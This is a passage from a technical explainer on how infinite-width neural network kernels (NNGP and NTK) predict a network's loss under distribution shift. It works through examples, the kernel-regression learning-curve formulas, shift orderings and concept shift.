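The second coefficient is negative because the first term alone would give 0.354 at 90 degrees, where the label is 0.

At 45 degrees, the mean is 0.573 and the variance is 0.134, as in the earlier example with two training inputs. The correct value is 0.707, so the squared error is 0.018, and adding the variance gives an expected loss of 0.152. At 180 degrees, the kernel value is 0 with the first training point and 0.318 with the second. The mean is then only −0.113, although the correct value is −1.

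| Angle | Correct value | Posterior mean | Squared error of mean | Variance | Expected loss of one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.707 | 0.573 | 0.018 | 0.134 | 0.152 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 135° | −0.707 | −0.214 | 0.243 | 0.388 | 0.632 |
| 180° | −1 | −0.113 | 0.787 | 0.887 | 1.674 |

(Each figure is rounded separately.)

At 180 degrees, a single network does worse on average than always predicting 0, which would give a loss of 1. Training has barely moved the mean prediction towards the correct value, and the variance is still close to its value before training.

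Now suppose the test distribution gives equal weight to 135 and 180 degrees. The OOD loss is 1.153 for a single network and 0.515 for an infinite ensemble, about 8 and 29 times their respective losses at 45 degrees, which lies between the training points. The ensemble has the lower loss in both cases, but its loss grows by a larger factor because it was so small at 45 degrees.

With the NTK mean and variance, the expected loss of a single network is 0.158 at 45 degrees and 1.869 at 180 degrees. The choice of kernel barely changes the predicted loss between the training points but changes it by about 12% on the far side of the circle.

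### The spread of the loss across initialisations

Networks that differ only in their random initial weights can have different OOD losses. To calculate the spread, we need to know how the outputs at different test inputs vary together. Under the NNGP posterior their covariance is

C(x, x') = K(x, x') − k(x)ᵀ(K_train + λI)⁻¹k(x'),

which equals v(x) when the two inputs are the same.

For a test set of M inputs, let eᵢ = μ(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ) be the error of the mean at input i, and let δᵢ be one network's deviation from the mean there. The network's test loss is

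L = (1/M) Σᵢ (eᵢ + δᵢ)².

Only the terms 2eᵢδᵢ and δᵢ² vary between networks. For jointly Gaussian deviations with mean zero, the covariance of δᵢ² and δⱼ² is 2Cᵢⱼ², and δᵢ is uncorrelated with δⱼ². This gives

Var(L) = (1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (2Cᵢⱼ² + 4eᵢeⱼCᵢⱼ).

In the worked example, the outputs at 135 and 180 degrees have covariance 0.493, a correlation of 0.84. The loss on a test set of these two inputs has mean 1.153 and standard deviation 1.39. Ignoring the covariance would give a standard deviation of 1.12, which is too small because a network whose output is too high at one input is probably too high at the other.

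A larger test set does not remove the spread in the loss, because the deviations at different test inputs are correlated. As the number of test inputs M grows, the variance of the loss approaches the average of 2C² + 4ee'C over pairs of independent test inputs, which is generally not zero. Here C is the covariance of the deviations at the two inputs, and e and e' are the errors of the mean there. If the deviations were independent, the variance would shrink like 1/M.

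Elsharkawy, Hooberman and Kahn (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks*, used these formulas with the NTK mean and covariance. They wanted error bars for particle physics measurements. Researchers currently get these error bars by training large ensembles. One of the paper's three tasks was to estimate an electron's energy from simulated readings of a calorimeter, a detector that absorbs particles and records where they deposit energy. Each example in this task was a list of 22,885 numbers. The other two tasks used the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, both treated as regression.

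For each task and training-set size, 150 networks with two hidden layers of only 30 units each were trained using gradient descent on the full training set and early stopping. The loss of every network was then measured on the same 10,000 test examples, and the mean and standard deviation of these losses were compared with the infinite-width values.

The mean loss was similar at finite and infinite width, and fell at a similar rate as the training set grew. The standard deviation divided by the mean had the same order of magnitude in both cases. This ratio levelled off once there were enough training examples, although the infinite-width ratio for the two image tasks did so only at larger sizes. A heuristic explanation is that the variance of the loss contains twice as many factors of the inverse NTK matrix as the mean loss, so the standard deviation and the mean should shrink at the same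 rate.

A constant ratio would be useful because finite-width corrections to these predictions involve arrays whose size grows with the fourth power of the number of training examples, reaching 10¹² entries for 1,000 examples. Elsharkawy and colleagues suggest that one might calculate the corrected ratio for a small training set and reuse it for larger ones.

The agreement had exceptions:

- When biases had a higher learning rate than weights, the ratio for finite networks on CIFAR-10 rose sharply, which the infinite-width calculation did not predict.
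- With Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, the ratio on the calorimeter task stayed roughly flat but differed by more than a factor of two from its value under plain gradient descent.

On MNIST, Elsharkawy and colleagues also compared the NTK with the NNGP, both at infinite width. The mean losses agreed very closely, and the ratios agreed to within a few percent when there were many training examples. They could not repeat the comparison on the other tasks because the kernel matrices were not numerically invertible. All their test data came from the training distribution, so these results don't show whether the predicted spread is accurate under a shift.

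At finite width, randomness in the initial gradients changes the kernel from one network to the next. The formulas above leave out this variation because the kernel is fixed at infinite width, where only the randomness of the initial function remains. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) separates these two sources, which have different effects on predictions in and out of distribution.

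### Classification

The simplest way to handle classification is to treat it as regression, as described earlier, with one output per class. The predicted class is the one with the largest posterior mean. All classes share the same kernel, so solving for c classes requires factorising only one P × P matrix instead of a matrix c times as wide (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2020, *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors*).

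The classes also share the same posterior variance. Averaged over the c outputs, the expected squared loss at x is

(1/c) Σ (μ_j(x) − g_j(x))² + v(x),

where the sum runs over the classes j. The formula for the spread changes too. Since the outputs are independent in the limit, part of their variation averages out, and

Var(L) = (1/M²c²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (2cCᵢⱼ² + 4Cᵢⱼ eᵢ·eⱼ),

where i and j now run over test inputs and eᵢ is the list of errors for all classes at input i.

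Adlam and colleagues compare three ways of turning the Gaussian outputs into a classifier's confidence in each class, which squared loss does not provide. The most direct method samples the outputs many times and counts how often each class has the largest one. Without label noise, this is also the fraction of networks from the posterior that would predict that class, so it can be used to predict the accuracy of a single network. A second method needs less computation. For each class, it multiplies the probabilities that the class's output is larger than each other class's output, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The third method applies the softmax function to the posterior means, which gives class j a probability proportional to exp(μ_j). It ignores the variance and needed an extra scaling factor, fitted on validation data, to give reasonable confidences. None of the three methods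 gives the Bayesian posterior of an actual classification model.

The alternative is to build the softmax into the model. The Gaussian process supplies one function per class, and the softmax of their values gives the probability of each label. This matches the cross-entropy loss of ordinary classifiers. The posterior then has no closed form, so Adlam and colleagues sample from it with elliptical slice sampling. Each step draws a new function from the prior, forms an ellipse through it and the current function, and moves to a random point on the ellipse where the training labels are probable enough. They average the softmax probabilities over many samples to get the predicted probabilities.

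With 45,000 training images and 10 classes, each sample contains 450,000 function values on the training set alone. Sampling took so much computation that Adlam and colleagues limited it to fully connected networks and convolutional networks without pooling. The results were sensitive to the weight variances and other settings, which they chose with 250 trials of an automatic tuning service.

With cross-entropy loss, the loss of an ensemble's averaged probabilities is never higher than the average loss of its individual networks, because the negative logarithm is convex. This holds even though cross-entropy loss doesn't split into an error term and a variance term.

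### Computing the prediction

For regression, including classification treated as regression, the whole calculation has five steps:

1. Choose the architecture, the nonlinearity and the weight and bias variances, and compute the kernel on all pairs of training inputs.
2. Choose the ridge and factorise K_train + λI.
3. Compute α from the training labels.
4. For each test distribution, compute k(x) and K(x, x), then μ(x) and v(x).
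5. Add the squared error of the mean and the variance, and average over the test inputs.

A new test distribution requires repeating only the last two steps.

The ridge represents label noise and also stabilises the calculation. Researchers usually choose it by validation. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues express it as a multiple of the average diagonal entry of K_train, so that the choice doesn't depend on the kernel's scale. They try zero and 14 values between 10⁻⁷ and 100 for this multiple, and report that this tuning was crucial for a fair comparison between the NNGP and the NTK. They also find that a ridge acts much like early stopping, with a larger ridge corresponding to a shorter training time.

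The labels in the worked example have no noise, so adding a ridge only increases the expected loss. A ridge of 0.1 raises it from 0.152 to 0.226 at 45 degrees and from 1.674 to 1.725 at 180 degrees.

To predict the loss on shifted data, the ridge should be tuned on a validation set from the training distribution, because tuning on the shifted data would use information that is supposed to be unavailable. The ridge that works best on the validation set may not be the best one after the shift.

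Validation accuracy also can't determine the variance term. The posterior mean depends only on the ratio of the ridge to the kernel's scale, so multiplying both by 10 leaves every predicted class unchanged but makes the variance 10 times larger. To predict a single network's loss, one has to take the scale from the network's weight variances or fit it using a measure that depends on the variance, such as the likelihood of the validation labels.

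For 50,000 training examples, K_train takes up 20 gigabytes in double precision. The time to factorise it grows with the cube of the number of training examples. After that, each posterior mean takes little computation, but each posterior variance takes time proportional to the square of the number of training examples. Computing the variances for 10,000 test inputs therefore takes work comparable to the factorisation.

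For some architectures, most of the computation goes into the kernel. A fully connected network requires only a few numbers per layer for each pair of images. A convolutional network with global average pooling, which averages over all positions before the output, requires the covariance between every position in one image and every position in the other. For all 60,000 images in CIFAR-10, each with 1,024 pixels, that is a matrix with about 60 million rows and columns. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues report that computing this kernel typically takes around 1,200 GPU hours, and that the NNGP requires about half the memory and computing time of the NTK.

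"Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks: an Empirical Study" handles larger training sets by splitting the data into batches, making a kernel prediction from each batch and averaging the predictions. This avoids factorising one kernel matrix for the whole training set, but ignores the kernel values between images in different batches. The paper uses this method mainly to add shifted and mirrored copies of the training images.

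Rounding errors can also make the calculation fail. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues found that pooling kernels become unreliable at about 10,000 training examples in single precision (float32), which is common in deep learning.

They explain this with a simple model. The eigenvalues of K_train fall roughly as a power law, with the i-th largest close to AP/iᵃ for P training examples and constants A and a. The smallest is then about AP¹⁻ᵃ. Rounding adds random errors of typical size s to the matrix entries, which can lower an eigenvalue by about s√(2P). Rounding errors overtake the smallest eigenvalue when

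P > (A / (s√2))^(2/(2a − 1)), provided a > 1/2.

The matrix may then have negative eigenvalues, which a true covariance matrix cannot have and which make the standard factorisation fail. In single precision, s is about 10⁻⁷, so with 50,000 examples the errors can produce eigenvalues of around −4 × 10⁻⁵.

Pooling kernels are vulnerable to this problem because their eigenvalues fall quickly. The eigenvalues of fully connected kernels and of convolutional kernels without pooling fall more slowly, so these kernels do not run into it as the dataset grows. Double precision (float64) reduces s to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which moves the predicted failure point for pooling kernels to around 10¹⁰ examples. A larger ridge also makes the eigenvalues positive again, but it loses whatever information the small eigenvalues carried.

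Most of the experiments described here use Neural Tangents, an open-source library from Google that derives the NNGP and NTK kernels from a description of the architecture. The prediction step is in Google's *Source code for neural_tangents._src.predict* (2019), where the function `gp_inference` takes the training kernel, the labels and a ridge, and returns a second function that gives the mean and full covariance matrix for any test set. The library stores the factorisation after the first call, so predictions for later test sets are faster.

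Two of its options affect the predicted loss. By default, it multiplies the ridge setting by the average diagonal entry, so a setting of 0.1 gives a ridge of 0.1 only if that average is 1. The user also has to choose `nngp`, `ntk` or `ntkgp`. The `ntk` option gives the distribution of networks trained by plain gradient descent, while `ntkgp` gives the posterior of a Gaussian process whose kernel is the NTK. Another function, `gradient_descent_mse_ensemble`, gives the mean and covariance after a finite training time.

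### Averages over networks and predictions for one network

All these predictions describe a population of networks with different random weights. They don't use the weights of any particular network, so we can't use them to determine whether its loss is above or below average. This uncertainty remains at infinite width, where the loss in the worked example has a standard deviation of 1.39 around a mean of 1.153.

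*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) fixes the weights of one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a fully connected network, and averages its output over random inputs. NNGP theory instead fixes the inputs and averages over random weights. Statistical physicists call the average for one fixed set of weights quenched and the average over weights annealed.

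The method takes a network's weights as input and tracks the distribution of the activations from layer to layer, starting from Gaussian inputs. It represents each distribution by its means, covariances and, for greater accuracy, higher-order cumulants, which are statistics that equal zero for a Gaussian. For ReLU networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than that of random sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, it was about 10 to 100 times lower.

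This method does not yet give the OOD loss of a trained network. It has good guarantees only for random weights, and Wu and colleagues list as open problems both trained networks and input distributions known only through examples. The direct way to find a trained network's OOD loss is still to measure it on labelled data from the test distribution.

The NNGP can use partial measurements, though. If a network comes from the posterior, its outputs at some test inputs are informative about its outputs at others, so we can condition on them as if they were noise-free training data. In the worked example, observing one network's output at 135 degrees reduces the variance of its output at 180 degrees from 0.887 to 0.261. This requires no test labels, but the posterior covariance must be accurate for that network.

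## What determines the average loss under a distribution shift?

The calculation so far used one training set. Averaging over all training sets of P examples from the same training distribution gives a learning curve, the expected test loss as a function of P, and shows which properties of a shift affect the average loss. Under a covariate shift, the loss of the mean predictor depends on how heavily the test distribution weights the parts of the target that the predictor has not yet learned. It also depends on how much the test distribution magnifies the random errors caused by the finite training set.

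Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula for this average that applies to any kernel. With the NNGP kernel, it gives the loss of the NNGP posterior mean, and with the NTK, it gives the loss of the mean of gradient-trained networks. Their experiments on images use the NTK.

### Eigenfunctions and learned fractions

An eigenfunction ψᵢ of the kernel is a function that the kernel only rescales when averaged over the training distribution:

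E[K(x, x') ψᵢ(x')] = ρᵢ ψᵢ(x), with x' from the training distribution.

The number ρᵢ is the eigenvalue of ψᵢ. We can choose the eigenfunctions so that, averaged over the training distribution, the square of each is 1 and the product of any two different ones is 0. The kernel is then the sum of ρᵢ ψᵢ(x) ψᵢ(x') over all i, and a random function from the Gaussian process is a sum of the eigenfunctions with independent Gaussian coefficients, where the coefficient of ψᵢ has variance ρᵢ.

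The target is also a sum of eigenfunctions, g(x) = Σ gᵢ ψᵢ(x), where gᵢ is the average of g(x) ψᵢ(x) over the training distribution. The training labels are the values of g plus independent noise of variance ε².

Averaged over training sets, the posterior mean is Σ mᵢ gᵢ ψᵢ(x), where

mᵢ = Pρᵢ / (Pρᵢ + κ).

The number mᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and is the fraction of eigenfunction i that the predictor has learned. The constant κ is the same for all eigenfunctions and satisfies

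κ = λ + (κ/P) Σ mᵢ,

where λ is the ridge. Since the fractions mᵢ themselves depend on κ, this equation usually has to be solved numerically.

When there is no ridge and κ is positive, the equation reduces to Σ mᵢ = P, so the learned fractions add up to the number of training examples. The eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues have the largest fractions. With a ridge, the sum is smaller than P.

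### The overlap matrix

Nothing in these quantities involves the test distribution. It enters only through the overlap matrix,

Oᵢⱼ = E[ψᵢ(x) ψⱼ(x)], with x from the test distribution.

Without a shift, this matrix is the identity. A diagonal entry above 1 means an eigenfunction takes larger values on the test inputs than on the training inputs. A non-zero off-diagonal entry means two eigenfunctions that were uncorrelated in training are correlated at test time, so errors in their coefficients can add up or cancel.

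Let E₀ be the average loss without a shift. After some rearrangement, the formula of Canatar and colleagues is

OOD loss = Σᵢ Σⱼ Oᵢⱼ (1 − mᵢ)gᵢ (1 − mⱼ)gⱼ + ((E₀ + ε²)/P) Σᵢ Oᵢᵢ mᵢ².

The first term is the squared error of the average predictor, which misses a part (1 − mᵢ)gᵢ of each coefficient. The second term comes from variation across training sets, which gives the learned coefficient of eigenfunction i a variance of mᵢ²(E₀ + ε²)/P and leaves different coefficients uncorrelated. E₀ is added to the noise variance ε² because the unlearned part of the target disturbs the fit much as label noise does.

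Setting O to the identity and solving for E₀ gives

E₀ = (B₀ + Aε²)/(1 − A), where B₀ = Σ (1 − mᵢ)² gᵢ² and A = (1/P) Σ mᵢ².

A shift can lower the loss as well as raise it. The average loss is lowest when the test distribution consists of only the input where the expected error is smallest.

### Assumptions behind the formula

The derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics. Averaging over training sets requires the average of log Z, which is hard to compute. The average of Zⁿ is easier to compute when n is a whole number, because Zⁿ then describes n copies (replicas) of the system that share the same training set. One computes this average for every whole number n, treats the result as a formula for any real n, and takes n to zero to recover the average of log Z. This extension from whole numbers to zero has not been proven valid in general.

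Canatar and colleagues make three further assumptions:

- The number of training examples goes to infinity, in a way that depends on the kernel and the data.
- For a random training input, the predictor's error is approximately Gaussian. The error is a sum over many uncorrelated eigenfunctions, which makes this plausible when no small group of them dominates.
- All replicas are statistically alike. They justify this by the convexity of kernel regression, which has only one solution.

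In the paper's simulations, the formula predicted average losses well even with a few training examples. The loss for a particular training set varies around this average, though the variation should shrink as the number of training examples, P, grows.

### The variance of a single network

For a single network drawn from the NNGP posterior, we have to add the posterior variance to this loss. Its average over training sets and test inputs is

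Σᵢ Oᵢᵢ ρᵢ (1 − mᵢ).

This follows from an intermediate step in the derivation. Canatar and colleagues start with a distribution over predictors at a given temperature, then lower the temperature to zero to isolate the kernel regression solution. At a temperature of one, the distribution is the Gaussian-process posterior with label-noise variance λ, and the same calculation gives its spread.

Without a shift, this sum equals κ − λ, so κ is the ridge plus the average posterior variance on the training distribution.

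For networks trained by plain gradient descent, the variance depends on both the NNGP kernel and the NTK, so this sum does not apply.

### An example with irrelevant directions

The simplest case is the kernel K(x, x') = x · x'/D for inputs with D coordinates. This is the NNGP kernel of a linear network with weight variance 1 and no biases. Suppose the training coordinates are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is the first coordinate, g(x) = x₁. There is no label noise and no ridge, D is large, and the number of training examples is P = aD with a < 1.

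The eigenfunctions are the D coordinates, all with eigenvalue 1/D, so they all have the same learned fraction. These fractions add up to P, so each one is P/D = a. The corresponding κ is 1 − a, and the loss without a shift is E₀ = 1 − a.

At test time, the first coordinate keeps its variance of 1, but all the others have variance s. The overlap matrix is then diagonal, with entries 1, s, s, and so on. The formula gives

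OOD loss = (1 − a)² + a(1 − a)s.

| Training examples per dimension (a) | s = 0 | s = 1 (no shift) | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.563 | 0.750 | 1.313 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 1.250 |
| 0.75 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 0.813 |

The target depends only on the first coordinate, but changing the distribution of the others can still change the loss. With fewer examples than dimensions, the training data do not determine which coordinates matter, so the predictor gives small random weights to the irrelevant ones. At a = 0.5, quadrupling the variance of the irrelevant coordinates raises the loss from 0.5 to 1.25, which is worse than the loss of 1 from always predicting 0. Removing their variance lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.25.

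We can check the result with geometry. Without noise or a ridge, the learned weight vector is the projection of the true one onto the space spanned by the P training inputs. Projecting onto a random space of P = aD dimensions keeps a fraction a of the true vector's squared length on average, so the error vector has squared length 1 − a. Its component along the first coordinate is close to 1 − a, which contributes (1 − a)². The remaining a(1 − a) is spread over the irrelevant coordinates, where the test distribution multiplies it by s.

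When s is above 2, the loss rises at first as the training set grows. For s = 4, it starts at 1 with no data, peaks at 1.333 when a = 1/3, and then falls towards 0. The first term of the formula always falls with more data, so the rise comes from the second term.

For a single network from the posterior, the extra variance is (1 − a)s. At a = 0.5 this raises the three losses to 0.25, 1 and 3.25.

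Label noise adds a term ε²as/(1 − a) to the loss. This term grows without limit as the number of training examples approaches the number of dimensions, because the predictor then has barely enough freedom to fit the noise exactly. The loss falls again beyond this point, a pattern known as double descent. The shift multiplies the noise term by s but does not change where it peaks.

### Directions missing from the training data

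In the previous example, more data eventually brings the loss to zero. This fails if the target depends on a direction in which the training data do not vary. For example, let the target be (x₁ + x₂)/√2, and suppose that x₂ is always 0 in training but has variance 1 at test time, like the other coordinates. The product of a test input with any training input does not involve x₂, so the prediction cannot depend on it. With a now counting training examples per direction that does vary, the loss is

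½(1 − a) + ½.

The loss stays at or above 0.5 no matter how many training examples we add. Canatar and colleagues call this remaining 0.5 the irreducible error. It would be 2 if x₂ had variance 4 at test time, and zero if x₂ stayed at 0.

Leaving a direction out of the training inputs can still lower the loss when data are scarce. Canatar and colleagues studied a target with 40 important directions and 20 minor ones, which carried about 0.5% of its variance. With 40 training examples and no ridge, the formula gives a loss of 0.333 times the target's variance if the training inputs vary in all 60 directions. If they vary only in the 40 important directions, the loss is about 0.005 times the variance, all of it irreducible. With enough data, the broader training distribution gives the lower loss, because only it lets the loss reach zero.

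If the training data vary in a direction that the kernel cannot represent, the part of the target along that direction acts as additional label noise. This noise can cause a double-descent peak even when the labels are exact.

### Choosing better and worse distributions

For real data, Canatar and colleagues treat a fixed set of images as the whole population and give each image a training probability and a test probability. The eigenfunctions then become the eigenvectors of a finite matrix. Since the formula is differentiable, they can use gradient descent on these probabilities to search for distributions that raise or lower the loss.

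They did this for 1,000 handwritten 8s and 9s, using the NTK of a ReLU network. They kept the training distribution fixed and found some test distributions on which the loss was lower than on the training distribution, and others on which it was higher. Images that were likely under the lower-loss distributions were unlikely under the higher-loss ones.

They also kept the test distribution uniform and optimised the training distribution for a given number of examples. For 30 examples, the most likely images were typical ones, close to the centre of their class as measured by the kernel. A distribution optimised for P examples put most of its probability on about P images. It worked best with up to P examples, and the loss stopped improving beyond that. So even when the test distribution is known, the best training distribution depends on the number of training examples and need not match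 the test distribution.

### Ordering shifts by their strength

The overlap matrix can have millions of entries, but random-feature models allow a simpler description. These are networks with one hidden layer in which ridge regression trains only the output weights. At infinite width, their predictions equal the NNGP posterior mean. In *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) calculate these models' loss exactly in a limit where the width, the number of training examples and the input dimension all grow in proportion. The training and test inputs are Gaussian with different covariance matrices. The target is a linear function with random weights, so no input direction is known in advance to be irrelevant to it. A linear target is less restrictive than it seems, because in this limit the model can learn only linear functions.

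The variance of the training inputs can be split among uncorrelated principal directions, and each direction has a ratio of test variance to training variance. A shift is "hard" if this ratio falls steadily as the training variance increases and the total variance does not decrease from training to test. It is "easy" if the ratio rises steadily and the total variance does not increase. The model learns high-variance directions first, so a hard shift tests it mostly on the directions it has learned least. Comparing two shifted distributions in the same way determines which shift is harder.

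If the training and test inputs have the same total variance, a harder shift always increases the squared error of the average predictor. It also increases the total loss if the label noise is small enough, which for ReLU units and inputs with an average variance of 1 means a noise variance of at most 1 − 2/π, or about 0.363. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, in *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, present this equal-variance case separately and note that standardising the inputs, a common preprocessing step, produces it.

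The table applies their formulas to an infinitely wide ReLU network, using the NNGP posterior mean. In training, a third of the directions have variance 2 and the rest have variance 0.5. There are two training examples per input dimension, the label noise has variance 0.363, and there is no ridge. Always predicting 0 would give a loss of 1 in every row.

| Test variance, strong directions | Test variance, weak directions | Type of shift | Loss | Slope |
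|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.67 | 0.17 | easy | 0.151 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.5 | none | 0.203 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | hard | 0.283 | 1.14 |
| 0.33 | 1.33 | harder | 0.335 | 1.23 |

Many shifts fit neither definition because the ratio rises in some directions and falls in others. The width and the nonlinearity can determine which of two such shifts gives the higher loss. Tripuraneni and colleagues give an example, with four groups of directions, where the order of two shifts reverses as the network gets wider. They derive upper and lower bounds on the loss for shifts that fit neither definition, but these are tight only when the ratio is close to monotonic. Large label noise can also reverse the order, since an easy shift may increase the variance more than a hard one. In their calculations, choosing the best ridge restored the expected order.

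At infinite width and with equal total variances, the optimal ridge in this model is the same for every test distribution, so tuning it on validation data from the training distribution doesn't increase the loss after a shift. At finite width, the optimal ridge can change considerably after a shift, especially for hard shifts and networks with fewer hidden units than training examples.

### A linear relation between the two losses

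The last column of the table concerns networks of finite width. Without a ridge, and with more hidden units n than training examples P, a finite width adds a term to the loss that is proportional to

1 / (n/P − 1).

This holds for both the shifted and the unshifted loss, with different constants. If we vary the width and plot the shifted loss against the unshifted loss, the points therefore lie exactly on a straight line. Its slope is the ratio of the two constants, which is at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones. In the last row of the table, widening the network enough to lower the unshifted loss by 0.1 lowers the shifted loss by 0.123.

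Tripuraneni and colleagues offer this as an explanation for a pattern in image classifiers. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues found that a 1.0% increase in accuracy on CIFAR-10 tends to come with a 1.7% increase on CIFAR-10.1, a test set with a natural distribution shift. The theory matches this pattern only qualitatively, since it concerns squared loss and varies only the width, whereas the classifiers also differed in architecture. In the theory, the relation stays nearly linear with a small ridge penalty but fails badly when there are fewer hidden units than training examples.

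For a hard shift, a slope above 1 also means that the gap between the two losses shrinks as the network gets wider. The gap predicted at infinite width is therefore the smallest in this family of networks, and it tends to underestimate the gap for narrower ones.

### Predicting learning curves from data statistics

Finding the eigenfunctions usually requires building and diagonalising a large kernel matrix. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull et al., 2025) avoids this with an approximation for kernels whose value does not change when both inputs are rotated together. These include the NNGP kernels and NTKs of fully connected networks.

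They approximate the eigenfunctions by products of Hermite polynomials, one for each principal direction of the data. For a coordinate z rescaled to have variance 1, the first three polynomials are 1, z and (z² − 1)/√2. To get the eigenvalue of a product, they raise the data variance in each direction to the power of the polynomial's degree in that direction, multiply the results together, and then multiply by a constant that depends on the kernel and the total degree. For example, the product of a linear polynomial along a direction of variance 0.5 and another along a direction of variance 0.1 has an eigenvalue of 0.05 times the constant for degree two.

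The prediction therefore requires only the covariance matrix of the inputs and the coefficients of the target in these polynomials, which they estimate from labelled examples. It matched the learning curves of kernel regression on CIFAR-5m (a large synthetic version of CIFAR-10), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. They proved the approximation for Gaussian data in two limiting cases and identified three conditions for it to work in practice:

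- The constants must fall quickly with the degree.
- For kernels such as the ReLU NTK, the data must vary in many directions, so that all inputs have similar lengths.
- The data must be close enough to Gaussian. The approximation worked less well on MNIST and on tabular data than on more complex images.

Karkada and colleagues draw their training and test data from the same distribution, so their results do not cover shifts. Extending them would require the overlap matrix of the Hermite polynomials. For one Gaussian coordinate whose variance is 1 in training and t at test time, the matrix's diagonal entries are t for the linear polynomial and (3t² − 2t + 1)/2 for the quadratic one. At t = 4 these are 4 and 20.5, so errors in the quadratic part of a target would grow about five times as much as errors in the linear part. Whether the approximation remains accurate enough when errors are magnified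 this much is an open question.

### Bounds and importance weighting

Statisticians usually study covariate shift through the density ratio w(x), which is an input's probability density under the test distribution divided by its density under the training distribution. If this ratio never exceeds some number W, the OOD loss of any predictor is at most W times its loss on the training distribution. Proving this bound doesn't require the replica method, but the bound can be far above the actual loss.

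In the example with irrelevant directions and Gaussian inputs, the ratio is unbounded for any s above 1, and the average of its square over the training distribution is infinite for s of 2 or more. With s = 1.5 and 100 irrelevant directions, that average is about 1.8 million, but the exact formula at a = 0.5 gives a loss of 0.625 instead of 0.5.

*Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (Della Vecchia, De Vito and colleagues, 2025) derives upper bounds for a predictor that corrects for the shift by multiplying the squared error on each training example by w(x), so that examples typical of the test distribution count for more. In the formula for the posterior mean, this replaces the ridge λ on the diagonal with λ/w(xᵢ), as if the labels of less relevant examples were noisier. Without a ridge, the weights have no effect, because the predictor fits every label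 anyway. The paper's main result is that a less computationally demanding version, which builds the predictor from a small random subset of the training inputs, can achieve the same guarantees as the full method.

Whether the correction is necessary depends on the target, according to two earlier results summarised by Della Vecchia and colleagues. If the target belongs to the kernel's function space (roughly, the functions that the kernel can represent with finite weights), ordinary kernel ridge regression with a suitable ridge achieves the best possible worst-case rate, provided the density ratio or its average square is bounded. If the target lies outside this space, ordinary regression may converge to the wrong function. For example, when a straight line is fitted to a curve, the best line for one range of inputs is not the best for another, and only weighting moves the fit towards the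 range of the test inputs.

*Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025) extends these guarantees to a wider class of methods and to targets outside the function space. It notes that the result for ordinary regression assumes uniformly bounded eigenfunctions, which is difficult to verify. Most of this work also treats the density ratio as known or bounded. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) removes both restrictions by estimating an unbounded ratio from unlabelled inputs, but assumes there are at least as many unlabelled inputs as labelled examples.

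### What the formula requires

The formula of Canatar and colleagues requires the test distribution, or enough inputs from it to estimate the overlap matrix. These inputs do not need labels, but estimating the target coefficients does require labelled data, and labels from the training distribution determine the target only where training inputs occur. In their digit experiments, Canatar and colleagues had labels for every image in both distributions. For test inputs unlike any training input, the formula assumes that the same sum of eigenfunctions still describes the target, which the training data cannot confirm.

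The eigenfunctions also take a lot of computation to find for large datasets. If the training set is fixed, calculating the posterior mean and variance directly is simpler and does not rely on the replica method. The averaged formula is more useful before the data have been collected, or for understanding why a shift raises the loss. Neither calculation accounts for feature learning.

### Changes in the labelling rule

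The formula assumes that the target is the same in training and testing. If the test labels follow a different function with coefficients hᵢ, the average predictor still has coefficients mᵢgᵢ, so the error in its i-th coefficient becomes hᵢ − mᵢgᵢ instead of (1 − mᵢ)gᵢ. The second term stays the same because it depends only on how the predictor varies between training sets.

Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, work this out for linear ridge regression. Their exact formula likewise has additional terms in the squared error of the average predictor and an unchanged variance. The earlier linear example shows the consequences. Suppose the inputs do not shift (s = 1), but the correct answer changes from x₁ in training to c x₁ at test time. The loss is then

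(c − a)² + a(1 − a) = c² + (1 − 2c)a.

More training data reduces the loss only if c is above 1/2. When c is 1/2, the loss is 0.25 regardless of the amount of data. If the first coordinate no longer has an effect (c = 0), the loss rises from 0 with no data to 1 as a approaches 1, because the network is learning a rule that no longer holds. Nguyen and colleagues find the same threshold with noisy labels when the ridge is optimal for the training distribution. If the new rule's weight vector also points in a different direction, c is its component along the old weight vector, divided by the old vector's length.

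When some directions have more variance than others, the training set size at which the loss rises depends on which directions the rule change affects. The model learns high-variance directions from few examples, so a change there can raise the loss when the training set is small. With more examples, the loss can then fall as the model learns the directions whose rule still holds. If the change affects low-variance directions, the loss can fall at first and then rise once the training set is large enough for the model to learn the outdated part of the rule.

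## What does the limit predict far from the training data?

Far outside the range of the training data, the labels constrain the prediction only weakly, and the architecture largely determines it. In ReLU networks, predictions grow in proportion to the norm of the input. With bounded nonlinearities they level off, and adding one normalisation layer to a ReLU network has the same effect. Test inputs can also differ from the training inputs in a direction along which those inputs never varied. Individual networks respond to such differences almost at random, which raises their loss.

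### ReLU networks along a ray

Consider a ReLU network without biases. Multiplying the input x by a positive constant c multiplies K⁰(x, x') by c and K⁰(x, x) by c², and leaves the angle between the inputs unchanged. The ReLU formula carries these factors through every layer, so

K(cx, x') = c K(x, x') and K(cx, cx) = c² K(x, x).

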